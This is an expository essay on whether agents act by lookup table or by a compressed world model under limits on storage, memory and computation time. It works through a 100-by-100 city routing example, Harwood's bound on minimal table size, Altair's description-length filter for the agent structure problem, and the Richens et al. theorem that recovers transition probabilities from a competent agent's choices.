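# Lookup tables versus compressed world models under time and space limits

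## Lookup tables, world models and the limits on an agent

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. A designer can work out the right action for every situation beforehand and store the answers in a lookup table, so that the agent only has to find the matching entry. Alternatively, the designer can store a world model, a compact description of how the surroundings behave, from which the agent calculates an action when it needs one. The two agents may behave identically, but a table tends to need much more space and much less time than a model. The better design therefore depends on whether space or time is scarcer. Computer scientists call this general pattern a trade-off between time and space.

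### Policies and tables

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) defines it as a function from histories to actions or, if the agent randomises, to probabilities over actions. A history is the sequence of states and actions so far. Some policies depend only on the latest state. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so the same agent can head for the station or the harbour, depending on the goal.

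A function of this kind doesn't specify how a machine computes it. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, separates the agent function, which is the abstract mapping, from the agent program, which is whatever physically runs. The chapter's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. A table could describe the same behaviour with a row for every sequence of perceptions, but it would be infinite unless the sequences had a maximum length. With four possible perceptions per step and the 1,000-step lifetime that the chapter considers, the table would have more than 10⁶⁰² rows, while the rule fits on one line.

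Strictly speaking, the rule and the table are two programs for one policy. Much of the literature also calls the program a policy, so a lookup table is usually defined as a policy that stores a separate entry for each situation it handles and retrieves the matching one. The essay *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* allows the entries to be in a shorthand code, with a small decoder. The program is still a table as long as one can point to the row for a particular input.

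A program can combine calculation with lookup. For example, a program that returns the square of a number's last digit can isolate that digit and then find its square in a ten-row table. In the discussion beneath the essay, its author argues that such a program does calculate the function, because its length stays fixed while it handles every possible input. A commenter adds that almost all real programs do both, which seems right.

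A policy is compressed if its stored form is smaller than the table of its behaviour. The vacuum cleaner's one-line rule is an extreme case. The definition concerns only size, so the rule qualifies even though it contains no information about what sucking does to dirt, which the cleaner does not need to work well.

### A city of 10,000 junctions

Consider a city laid out as a grid of 100 by 100 junctions. Neighbouring junctions are joined by 19,800 streets, some of which are closed. The open streets run both ways and are equally long, and every junction can still be reached from every other. Given its location and destination, the agent must choose north, east, south or west so as to stay on a shortest route.

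A full table has one entry for every pair of start and destination, or 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ entries. Each entry stores one of four directions in 2 bits, so the table occupies 25 megabytes. The agent finds its move in one lookup.

A map needs only one bit per street, to record whether it is open or closed. This takes about 2.5 kilobytes, roughly a ten-thousandth of the size of the table, but the agent also needs a short program to search the map. The search starts at the destination and marks the junctions one street away, then the unmarked junctions one street beyond those, and so on until it reaches the agent's position. The agent then takes the street by which the search reached it. For a distant destination, the search may have to visit all 10,000 junctions.

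The same search can build the table. If it starts from one destination and runs to the end, it gives the right move towards that destination from everywhere in the city. Repeating this for every destination takes about 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ visits.

Real street maps fit this form fairly closely. Wu, Zimmerman and colleagues wanted drivers to get directions without revealing where they were (*Privacy-Preserving Shortest Path Computation*, 2016). They split any junction with more than four exits, gave every street a compass direction, and stored the first move of each shortest route in two bits. They filled in the entries by running Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard search that handles streets of unequal length, from every junction. A network of 7,000 junctions gave close to 50 million entries.

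They then compressed the table for Los Angeles more than tenfold without introducing errors. The result is a halfway case, much smaller than the table but not a street map. For each junction, it stores one short list of numbers for when the junction is the starting point and another for when it is the destination. To get one of the two bits, the program multiplies the starting point's list by the destination's list term by term, adds the products and takes the sign of the sum. A second pair of lists gives the other bit.

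### What counts as a world model

The term "world model" is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses that range from models of dynamics to video generators and learned simulators. It also points out that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, so the city map can count as one even though it leaves out nearly everything about the city.

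Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use an exact definition of a world model from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. The transition function of an environment gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A world model is any approximation to this function with a bounded error. In the city, this means knowing where each move leads from each junction, including the moves that a closure blocks. The definition does not specify whether the agent ever uses the approximation.

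Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, take the opposite approach and look inside the system. For them, a neural network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, can recover a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. The function has to be simple because a complicated one might be doing the modelling itself. Their criteria cover only the current state and leave the effects of actions to later work. They also do not accept accuracy as sufficient. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, but they find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

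For questions about how an agent chooses, it makes sense to combine parts of each definition. A world model is then information that predicts the result of an action in a given state, stored in a form the policy uses. The city map qualifies because the search program reads it at every step.

The full table shows why the last clause is needed. The entry for two neighbouring junctions gives the direct street between them if it is open and another direction if it is closed, so anyone with the table could reconstruct all 19,800 bits of the map. The agent just fetches one entry and drives on, never reconstructing the map. The table therefore determines a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues, but the agent that runs on it has none in the narrower sense. Li and colleagues report heated conversations about world models in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, and this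 ambiguity must account for some of them.

### Four kinds of limit

To say that an agent has "limited resources" can mean at least four things.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write the policy down, including its data. Working memory is the space the policy may use while it runs. Time per decision is the number of computing steps between receiving a situation and giving an action. Precomputation is work done before a situation arises, whose results the agent keeps for later use, and that too can be more than anyone can afford. For the two designs in the city the figures are these:

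| | Full table | Map and search |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 25 MB | about 2.5 kB, plus a short program |
| Working memory | a 27-bit address | 1.25 kB of marks, plus a queue of junctions to examine |
| Time per decision | one lookup | up to 10,000 junction visits |
| Precomputation | about 10⁸ junction visits | none |

Description length and computation time are easy to confuse because both are called complexity. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, separates them with an example from chess. When only a few pieces remain, the rules of chess and of optimal play determine whether each position is won, drawn or lost. The complete table of results therefore has a very short description, but generating it takes an enormous amount of computation. By contrast, a random string of digits has no description much shorter than itself, but a program that stores the string can print it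 without any search.

Sunehag connects the two quantities with work-bounded complexity, the least extra information a system needs to reach a result within a given amount of work. Reducing the allowed work can raise this minimum but never lower it. In the city example, it is at most roughly 2.5 kilobytes plus a search program for an agent that can make 10,000 visits, and at most roughly 25 megabytes for one that can make only a single lookup.

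Working memory has to be counted separately from description length because a short program can use a lot of memory. Suppose the agent carries only the map and the search program, but runs every search when it is switched on and stores the results. Its description is still about 2.5 kilobytes, but after the first 10⁸ visits it answers from a 25-megabyte table. A cap on description length alone allows this. Preventing it would also require a cap on working memory or preparation time.

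Unlike the computation for each decision, precomputation is done in advance, but it may have to be repeated. If one more street closes, the map changes by a single bit, while any number of entries in the table may now be wrong. Sunehag therefore measures what a stored resource contributes to the present task separately from the work of constructing it. For example, one can remove the opening book from a chess engine, hold everything else fixed, and measure how much more work the engine needs to play equally well.

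Sunehag allows a resource such as a table on a distant server to fall inside or outside the system, provided that the boundary stays fixed throughout a comparison. For comparing tables with models, the sensible boundary includes everything the policy consults, since otherwise a remote table would not count towards the agent's storage.

On a continental road network, a full lookup table would answer queries much faster than search but would need far more memory and preparation. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compares the space, preparation time and query time of different methods on the road network of Western Europe, which has 18 million junctions. Plain search with Dijkstra's algorithm used 0.4 gibibytes of memory and needed no preparation. On average, it examined 9.3 million junctions and took about 2.2 seconds per query. A full table of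 distances would need 145.5 hours of preparation and more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of memory, and would answer in 0.06 microseconds. Nobody built that table, so the query time given is the time of one memory access on the test machine. Bast and colleagues suspect that a machine with so much memory would be slower.

### The two claims

Researchers compare lookup tables with world models largely because they want to infer what is inside an agent from how well it behaves. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its policy determines an approximate world model, whatever its training or architecture. Cifuentes extended the result to agents that randomise and to partially observed environments.

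In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, a "bounded" agent has bounds on its failure rate and on the number of successive sub-goals it can handle. The theorem puts no limit on storage or computing time, so a gigantic lookup table can satisfy its assumptions as well as any planner can. It also does not show that the agent uses the model its policy determines.

Tables are a general obstacle to inferring structure from behaviour. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a large enough table can exactly reproduce any finite record of situations and actions. The same objection applies to the agent structure problem, the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal structure. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* remarks that any policy that performs well could have a table version. Since no real agent has unlimited space, one might hope to rule out tables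 by considering resource limits as well as behaviour.

One claim is that storage limits favour world models, and another is that time limits favour lookup tables. If an agent acts well with far less storage than a table of its behaviour would need, its policy must be compressed, and supposedly the compression will take the form of a world model. If an agent has plenty of storage but must act before it could finish a calculation, it does better with answers prepared in advance.

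In the city, a one-megabyte cap on description length rules out the full table but leaves room for the map. A cap of 100 junction visits per decision still allows the table, but limits search to nearby destinations. Under both caps, neither design is adequate. The goal is then to find the best program that the given machine can run, a standard known as bounded optimality.

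## How a limit on storage rules out large lookup tables

In the city of 10,000 junctions, a one-megabyte cap rules out the full table because that table takes 25 megabytes. The same reasoning can apply to an agent whose program nobody has read, as long as somebody knows how long the program is. It has three premises:

1. The policy's program is at most B bits long.
2. The policy gives the right answer in N different situations.
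3. A lookup table with the right answers for those N situations would be longer than B bits.

So the program is not a lookup table. Testing alone cannot prove this, because a large enough table can reproduce any finite set of answers. The hard part is finding how small such a table can be.

Philosophers know the argument from debates about the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour. It would pass the test without being intelligent, so Block concluded that passing does not prove intelligence. Shieber (2007) replied in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that the size of such a machine grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and that no physical object has that much storage.

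Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation a machine could memorise. He estimates that speech carries about 17 bits per second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across), would be enough for conversations of up to 36.6 seconds. Multiplying the universe's radius by ten would add only 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store reduces the limit from 36.6 seconds to about 27.

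### The smallest table

Ordinary programs are far smaller than the universe, so ruling out a table requires a more exact bound. Alfred Harwood derives one in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. The table has m entries in total, counting inputs and outputs together, and it stores each entry in a shorthand code. If string i occurs nᵢ times and its codeword is lᵢ bits long, the table's length is

L = Σ nᵢlᵢ.

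The codewords cannot all be short, because the program has to detect where one entry ends and the next begins. Any code that allows this satisfies the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1, where lᵢ is the length of the i-th codeword in bits. A one-bit codeword takes up half of the allowed total, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and so on.

The shortest table spends the whole budget. To find it, Harwood minimises L subject to Σ 2^(−lᵢ) = 1, using Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising under a constraint. This gives nᵢ = λ ln 2 · 2^(−lᵢ) for every string, where λ is an unknown constant. Adding up these equations gives m = λ ln 2, and therefore

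lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ) and L_min = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ).

Common strings get short codewords and rare strings get long ones. A real table would be somewhat longer, because each codeword has a whole number of bits and the program also needs instructions for searching and decoding.

If N inputs have N different outputs, and no string appears as both, the table has 2N entries that occur once each and needs at least 2N log₂(2N) bits. This comes to 9,989 bits for 501 pairs and 10,011 for 502. A 10,000-bit program that answers 502 inputs correctly therefore cannot be a table of this kind. If we also knew that searching and decoding took at least 2,000 bits, 413 pairs would be enough to rule out such a table.

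Harwood's own example is a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to whatever string it receives. Ruling out a lookup table for this program takes about 31,500 correct answers. For a one-gigabyte program with distinct outputs, it takes about 142 million.

Random tests need far fewer answers but have a small chance of error. Shieber uses them to infer a general ability from a sample. If a program is right on no more than half of all possible inputs, the probability that it gets more than 75 of 100 random inputs right is below about 1 in 500. With 1,000 inputs and the same pass mark of 75%, it is around 1 in 10²⁷. Suppose Harwood's program accepts strings of 40 bits, of which there are about 10¹². Passing the test would then be strong evidence that it handles at least 5 × 10¹¹ inputs, many more than a million-bit table could hold. Even one correct answer to a random input would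 be strong evidence against such a table, because a table limited to 31,500 of these strings would contain the chosen one with a probability of about 1 in 35 million.

The bound is weaker for many-to-one functions, which give the same output for many inputs. If half the answers are "yes" and half are "no", each answer takes only two bits, but each input still takes log₂(2N) bits. The total is N(log₂(2N) + 2) bits, so ruling out a table in a 10,000-bit program takes 792 pairs instead of 502. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* therefore recommends testing inputs whose outputs should differ widely. It also notes that with only a few possible inputs, the table may be shorter than a program that computes the function.

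### Tables that do not store their inputs

The city's table is smaller than Harwood's bound. For 10⁸ trips and four equally common directions, the bound is 10⁸ × (log₂(2 × 10⁸) + 3) bits, or about 382 megabytes, but the table takes 25 megabytes. Harwood assumes that a table stores some representation of each input. The city's table stores only directions, because the numbers of the two junctions serve as the address of each entry.

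A program can do much the same with arbitrary inputs, not just neatly numbered junctions, by hashing them, which means turning each one into a number by a fixed calculation. *Modern Minimal Perfect Hashing* (Lehmann, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) surveys functions that assign each of n known inputs its own number from 1 to n without storing the inputs. Such a function needs at least about 1.44 bits per input, and practical versions come very close to that. The program can then use the number as an address in a plain array of answers. Other methods, called retrieval structures, need barely more space than the answers themselves. However, the program cannot recognise an input outside the original set, so it returns an arbitrary answer for it.

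When a reader raised hashing in the comments on Harwood's essay, Harwood replied that a program smaller than the bound must capture a nontrivial fact about the function. This is true of a program that isolates a number's last digit before looking up its square. It does not seem true of a perfect hash function, which depends only on the set of inputs and would work equally well if all the answers were changed. Each input still has its own cell, so a program that uses one is a lookup table in the ordinary sense.

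A safer bound counts only the answers. Applying Harwood's formula to the output column alone gives N log₂ N bits for N distinct outputs and N bits for evenly split yes-or-no answers. For a 10,000-bit program, the number of correct pairs needed to rule out a table becomes:

| | Table stores inputs and answers | Table stores answers only |
|---|---|---|
| All answers distinct | 502 | 1,003 |
| Half "yes", half "no" | 792 | 10,001 |

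For the city, the safer bound is two bits per trip, or 25 megabytes in total. The one-megabyte cap still rules out the table, though by a factor of 25 rather than nearly 400.

A program can get below this bound if the answers follow a pattern. Hermann and Lehmann (2025), in *Learned Static Function Data Structures*, combine a table with a machine-learning model. For each input, the model predicts how likely each answer is, and the program assigns shorter codewords to likelier answers. The table stores the codeword for the true answer, so it takes less space when the model predicts well. This reduced the space by up to a factor of ten on real data and up to a thousand on synthetic data.

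Such a program is partly a table and partly a calculation. The length argument correctly implies that it is not a pure table, but doesn't show how much of it is a table. Harwood accepts that ruling out a lookup at any point in a program would require counting distinct outputs instead of inputs. Counting outputs doesn't help in the city, where a program could do nearly all its computation by search and still end with a lookup in a four-row table of directions.

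### Is computing only compression?

Another reader of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* objected that, for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way to compress its lookup table. Harwood agrees that if two programs give the same output for every conceivable input, either can be seen as a compression of the other. But when there are more possible inputs than the table can hold, the table must fail on some of them, while a program that computes the function does not. Harwood's examples are people, who do not store every possible sensory input, and language models, which could not contain every possible sentence.

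The reader replied that one can test a black box on a very broad set of inputs, and that which algorithm the box uses matters more than whether it is a table. Harwood saw no real disagreement left between them.

The objection seems right for the tested inputs. The length argument establishes only that the program has compressed the answers to those inputs. It does not guarantee that the program will answer new inputs correctly because, as Harwood points out, the program may be computing a different function that happens to agree on the tested ones.

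### Altair's filter

Harwood's interest in tables comes from the agent structure problem, the question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces the question's recent history to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. If the answer is yes, one could infer from a system's behaviour how agent-like it is inside. According to Dovetail, a negative answer would also be useful, since it would mean that systems can perform reliably without the structure that makes agents dangerous.

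johnswentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, proposes a specific version. If a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states, it should very probably contain a world model and a search process. These must be separate parts that exchange only limited information with the rest of the system. A proof that the system merely behaves as if it had them would earn no credit.

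Tables stand in the way of any such theorem. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair proposes to remove them with a cap on description length. Suppose that every policy in some class runs for t steps in every environment in another class. The filter keeps the policies that perform well enough and are short enough:

POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}.

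Here perf is the policy's overall performance, r is the required level, len is the description length, and n is the cap. A full table needs a row for every sequence of observations. With two observations possible per step, there are 2^t sequences of length t, or more than a billion after 30 steps, so full tables soon exceed any fixed cap. But if the cap is too low, it also excludes every real agent.

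The exponential growth depends on a large variety of environments. In a single deterministic environment, a given policy receives only one sequence of observations, and a table with t rows can reproduce its behaviour for t steps. Variety also matters because a simple policy can be enough for a narrow set of environments. Altair notes that if the environments are all mazes without loops, a policy can always reach the exit by following the left-hand wall. That policy is very short and performs perfectly, but has no interesting agent structure.

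Altair hopes for a theorem about the policies that remain. Let struct(π) measure how agent-like a policy's structure is, from 0 to 1. Under the theorem, every remaining policy would have struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is a function of the running time, the cap and the shortfall from ideal performance. Ideally, ε would approach zero as the run got longer and performance got closer to ideal. One could then calculate the minimum amount of agent structure in a neural network from its parameter count, running time and performance.

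No such theorem exists yet, and Altair says that the proposal is "still not a conjecture". The measure struct has no definition beyond a suggestion that an ideal agent scores 1 and perhaps a table 0. Altair has not settled on a definition of perf either, although the most natural candidate is expected utility, a probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. The classes of environments and policies are also undecided. The policy class needs particular care because each member must have a definite length and structure as well as a behaviour.

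### Tables built at start-up

A cap on description length would not exclude every agent that acts by lookup. A short program can build a large table when it starts, as the agent with the city map could. *GAZP vs. GLUT* explains that programmers sometimes want such a table because a program may have plenty of computing time while it initialises but very little once it is running. Its example is a table of products for all pairs of numbers from 1 to 100. The table has 10,000 entries, but a few lines of code can fill it in.

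If the city agent does this, it is still correct to infer from length that the designer's program is a map with a search procedure. But it would be wrong to conclude that the agent searches the map whenever it chooses a street.

A one-megabyte cap on working memory would stop the agent from building the full table, but it would still allow an agent whose description already contains the table. Ruling out both agents requires limiting the size of the description as well. Even with both caps, the agent can store part of a table. The moves towards one destination take 2.5 kilobytes, so one megabyte of working memory can hold the moves for 400 of the 10,000 destinations.

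Altair's formalism represents a policy's internal memory as a set of states M, but the filter restricts only len(π). *Realizability for finite state reactive agents* instead isolates finite internal memory as a resource.

### Growing environments

Altair also suggests using robustness to filter out tables, because any finite table runs out of rows if the environments become large enough. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026) turns this idea into a theorem about finite automata, which are machines that have a fixed number of internal states and move between them as they read an input one symbol at a time. Each state has an action attached, and the policy takes the action of the state the machine ends in. The theorem assumes that the machine is finite but does not require a specific cap B.

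The argument uses a sequence of ever larger environments, each containing the states and goals of the one before. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all combinations of starting state and goal. Its robustness is the rate at which this sum grows along the sequence. A table policy has finitely many rows and a default action d, which it takes whenever no row matches.

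Let C be the set of starting combinations that appear somewhere in the table. The starting state and goal remain part of the policy's input throughout a run. If a run starts from a combination outside C, it therefore never matches a row, and the policy takes action d at every step. In the k-th environment this gives

perf(table, k) ≤ |C| + perf(always d, k).

The first term never grows. In the long run, a table therefore does no better than its default action, however many rows it has.

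The proof also works for a sequence of separate environments, such as two cities. Suppose a table contains every trip in the city of 100 by 100 junctions and its default action is "north". In a second city, with 1,000 by 1,000 junctions and every street open, the table succeeds only if the destination is due north of the start or the agent is already there. About 0.05% of the 10¹² trips meet this condition. The 10⁸ trips stored for the first city amount to another 0.01% of the second city's total.

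By the inequality above, a policy whose performance grows faster than that of every default action cannot be a table policy. At least two of its actions must therefore each be the answer to infinitely many inputs. If only one were, a finite table could list all the exceptions and use that action as its default. A machine with finitely many states can handle infinitely many inputs only by returning to states it has already visited. For each of the two actions, there must be a loop on the way to a state that gives that action. The machine therefore contains at least two of these loops, which are called classifying cycles in the proof.

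These cycles may be, for example, two states that each give a different action and that the machine never leaves once it enters one. A single loop through two states with different actions also counts as two cycles here. A table policy, by contrast, can always take the form of a branching tree whose paths all end in one default state.

A machine with such cycles can handle the large city. It compares the east–west coordinates of the agent and the destination in binary, one pair of digits at a time, starting with the most significant. At the first difference, it moves to an "east" or "west" state and stays there for the rest of the input. If the two coordinates are equal, it compares the north–south coordinates in the same way. A few states are enough for a city of any size, as long as every street is open.

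The theorem has a counterpart for pushdown automata, which add a simple form of unlimited memory called a stack, but whether it extends to general computers (Turing machines) is still unknown. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* acknowledges that having two cycles falls far short of making a machine an agent. For example, the machine that compares coordinates recognises a pattern shared by infinitely many trips but has no map of the streets.

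## Whether a compressed policy must contain a world model

The machine that compares coordinates has a compressed policy but contains no map. A length cap like the one in Altair's filter can therefore show that a program is not a lookup table without showing that it contains a world model.

A policy can be much shorter than its table only if the right actions follow some pattern. Most possible tables have no such pattern. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 500 tables of a given length can be generated by a program at least ten bits shorter.

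The pattern has to come from the world and the goals, but it need not be knowledge of what each action does. Suppose that street closures leave the city of 10,000 junctions with no loops. There are then 9,999 open streets and a single route between any two junctions, so an agent can reach any destination by following the left-hand wall, as in Altair's mazes. A complete tour runs along every street twice, so the agent arrives within 19,998 moves. It has to see which streets are open at its current junction and recognise its destination, but it stores nothing about the city, and the same few lines of code work for all 10,000 destinations.

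The rule relies on the city having no loops, since otherwise the agent might circle one block forever. But knowing that there are no loops doesn't tell the agent where any particular street leads. The rule also fails at the original task of staying on a shortest route, because at a fork the agent takes the leftmost street whether or not its destination lies that way.

### One destination or many

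If the agent must take shortest routes to one fixed destination, the table needs 10,000 entries of 2 bits, or 20,000 bits. The map takes 19,800 bits, and the agent also needs a program to search it. That program would have to be smaller than 200 bits, or 25 bytes, for the map to save any space. The designer therefore has no storage reason to prefer the map, and the table is faster.

With G destinations, the table grows to 20,000 × G bits because each destination needs its own answers. The map stays the same size, since those answers all depend on the same streets. Even with two destinations, the map and search program together take less space than the table if the program is smaller than about 2.5 kilobytes.

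The number of destinations also affects how much an observer could learn about the streets from the table. With one destination, the agent's routes use 9,999 streets, so the observer can infer that those are all open. The observer can also infer that any street that would have provided a shortcut is closed, but can't tell whether the rest are open. If every street in the city is open, for example, the table would still be correct after the closure of any or all of the other 9,801.

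A table with more destinations determines more of the map, and 5,000 are enough to determine all of it. If the junctions are coloured like the squares of a chessboard, every street joins a black junction to a white one, so a table for the 5,000 black destinations has an entry for every pair of neighbours.

### Recovering a model from behaviour

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the disorder of its surroundings must have a deterministic policy. This policy counts as the model, even if it takes the same action in every state.

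Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns the transition probabilities themselves. It assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the current state and does not randomise. Each of its goals is a chain of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state in the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such chains. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

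Finally, the agent must be competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. If P is the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the policy then determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ), for n > 1.

The proof gives a procedure for finding P̂. Suppose one street in the city crosses a drawbridge, and each attempt to cross succeeds with probability 0.3. An experimenter who doesn't know this number offers the agent a choice of two goals. The agent can go left first and then succeed in at most k of 100 attempts to cross, or go right first and then succeed in more than k of 100. Its first move commits it to one of these goals.

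The experimenter repeats the offer with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and records only the first move. When k is small, "more than k" is the more likely outcome. An ideal agent switches to "at most k" when that becomes more likely, at k = 30, the median number of successes. The experimenter subtracts a half from 30, divides by 100 and gets an estimate of 0.295.

A goal with 100 attempts has a depth of 201, because each attempt adds two sub-goals, reaching the bridge and getting a particular result, and the first move adds one more. At this depth, the bound on the error is 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.145 for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate. For any failure rate below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth grows.

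This precision does not extend to rare events. If the crossing succeeded only once in 100 attempts, the bound at the same depth would be about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. The bound is zero when an action always or never has a given result. In the original city, where each street is either open or closed, one question per street would recover the whole map.

The result depends on the long horizon. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that care only about the state immediately after their next action. The policy of even a perfect agent of this kind may contain no information about the transition probabilities. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every policy is optimal whatever those effects are, so the same policy is compatible with any transition probability between 0 and 1.

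### Information and structure

The theorem applies equally to a lookup table because the experimenter in this procedure never looks inside the agent. The policy contains information about the world, but the agent need not store that information in a separate structure.

Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no storage could hold a row for each, but the proof uses only a tiny fraction of them. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 attempts, each combination gives 101 questions, one for each k from 0 to 100. For a fixed starting state, a table of the agent's first moves takes 202,000 bits, or about 25 kilobytes.

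This table is easy to compress. For each combination, an ideal agent's answers switch only once, so a program can store the switching point in 7 bits instead of storing 101 answers. This shrinks the table to 14,000 bits, or less than 2 kilobytes. Each switching point, divided by 100, is approximately a transition probability. In this case, the compressed policy contains a world model, because the compressed table lists what each action does in each state and the program uses that list to choose the first move.

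But the program need not use this list for anything else. Cifuentes proves that after the first move, an agent can achieve these goals as well as any other agent by moving at random. The goals have no deadline, so a random walk will eventually reach the bridge as often as necessary. The program makes one well-informed bet and then moves at random, which is not what people usually mean by planning with a world model.

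The poster *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, sums up the result as "Agents = World models", which seems too strong. The goals in the proof are in effect questions about transition probabilities, and an agent that answers them all correctly must have the answers in some form.

In the accompanying experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, using between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. They then recovered the transition probabilities with a simplified version of the procedure. The mean error fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents on short goals to 0.031 for the most experienced on long ones. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. But all of these agents had learned an explicit model and planned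 with it, so the experiment confirms that one can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It does not show what an agent of another design would contain.

Changing a policy's stored information would help to distinguish a structure the policy uses from information it merely contains. If someone changes one bit of the city map so that an open street appears closed, the search program reroutes the agent on every trip that would have used that street. Changing one entry in the full table affects only the trips that consult that entry, because the table has no single place where the state of a street influences all the routes that depend on it.

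### How much one policy can reveal

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call the goals in the drawbridge procedure unnatural and consider a more standard task. Their agent maximises a single reward function, and its reward depends on which state it is in. They ask how many bits an observer learns about the world from seeing the optimal policy.

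Harwood and colleagues consider an observer who initially regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely in a world with n states and m actions. There are mⁿ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. They prove that learning which of these is optimal gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world.

The proof divides the space of possible worlds into parts according to which policy is optimal. The first step is to show that all the parts have the same volume. Take any two policies and a world in which the first is optimal. In every state where the policies choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions. The second policy now has the same effects as the first had in the old world, so it is optimal in the new one. Swapping again restores the old world, and the swap does not change volumes, so the two policies' parts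 have equal volume.

Ties between policies could still make the division fail, so the proof also shows that they are negligible. The difference in performance between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing a world in which one of the two policies does better. Almost every world therefore has a single optimal policy, and learning which it is reduces the space of possible worlds to 1/mⁿ of its former volume, which corresponds to n log₂ m bits of information.

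The result holds for any reward function that varies between states, whether the agent maximises its average reward, its total over several steps, or a sum that gives less weight to later rewards. For other prior beliefs about the world, n log₂ m is an upper limit. In the city, this limit is 20,000 bits for one destination, but the policy must carry less information because the entire map has only 19,800 bits.

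A table that lists one of m actions for each of n states takes n log₂ m bits. If the world is drawn at random from the uniform prior and the agent has one reward function, all mⁿ policies are equally likely, so no code can store them in fewer bits on average. The agent can therefore expect no benefit from compression.

A full model would be far longer. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy takes about 46 bits, but the model consists of 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities. The difference is more striking for a world as large as the city. In the table below, the unstructured world has 10,000 states and 4 actions, and any action may lead to any state:

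| | City | Unstructured world |
|---|---|---|
| Table for one destination | 20,000 bits | 20,000 bits |
| Table for 10,000 destinations | 25 MB | 25 MB |
| World model | about 2.5 kB | 50 MB at one bit per probability |

Even with only one bit per probability, the model of the unstructured world takes twice as much space as the table for all 10,000 destinations. The city map is small only because each move leads to a neighbouring junction or nowhere. Having many goals therefore makes a model worthwhile only if the world also has a compact description.

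Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent stores its information. Their theorem covers only perfectly optimal agents, and they leave open how much a nearly optimal policy would reveal.

### Randomising agents and hidden states

Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions of Richens and colleagues. Cifuentes allows the agent to randomise, as long as its failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every choice, and the experimenter would learn nothing from its answers. For a perfect agent at the drawbridge, randomising raises the bound on the error from 0.046 to about 0.069. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the probabilities if the agent is deterministic.

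The theorem holds even if the agent cannot see which state it is in. This is odd, because every state could look the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real states, so the agent has to know which result is likelier when it makes its first move. It may then achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that could not tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. A penalty for taking longer might also make the theorem false, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

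Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows hidden states but defines the tests in terms of observations. The agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will produce a given observable result. It only needs to do well on average, whereas Richens and colleagues require competence on every goal. If its average loss is small, it must usually choose the right side of bets that are not close to even.

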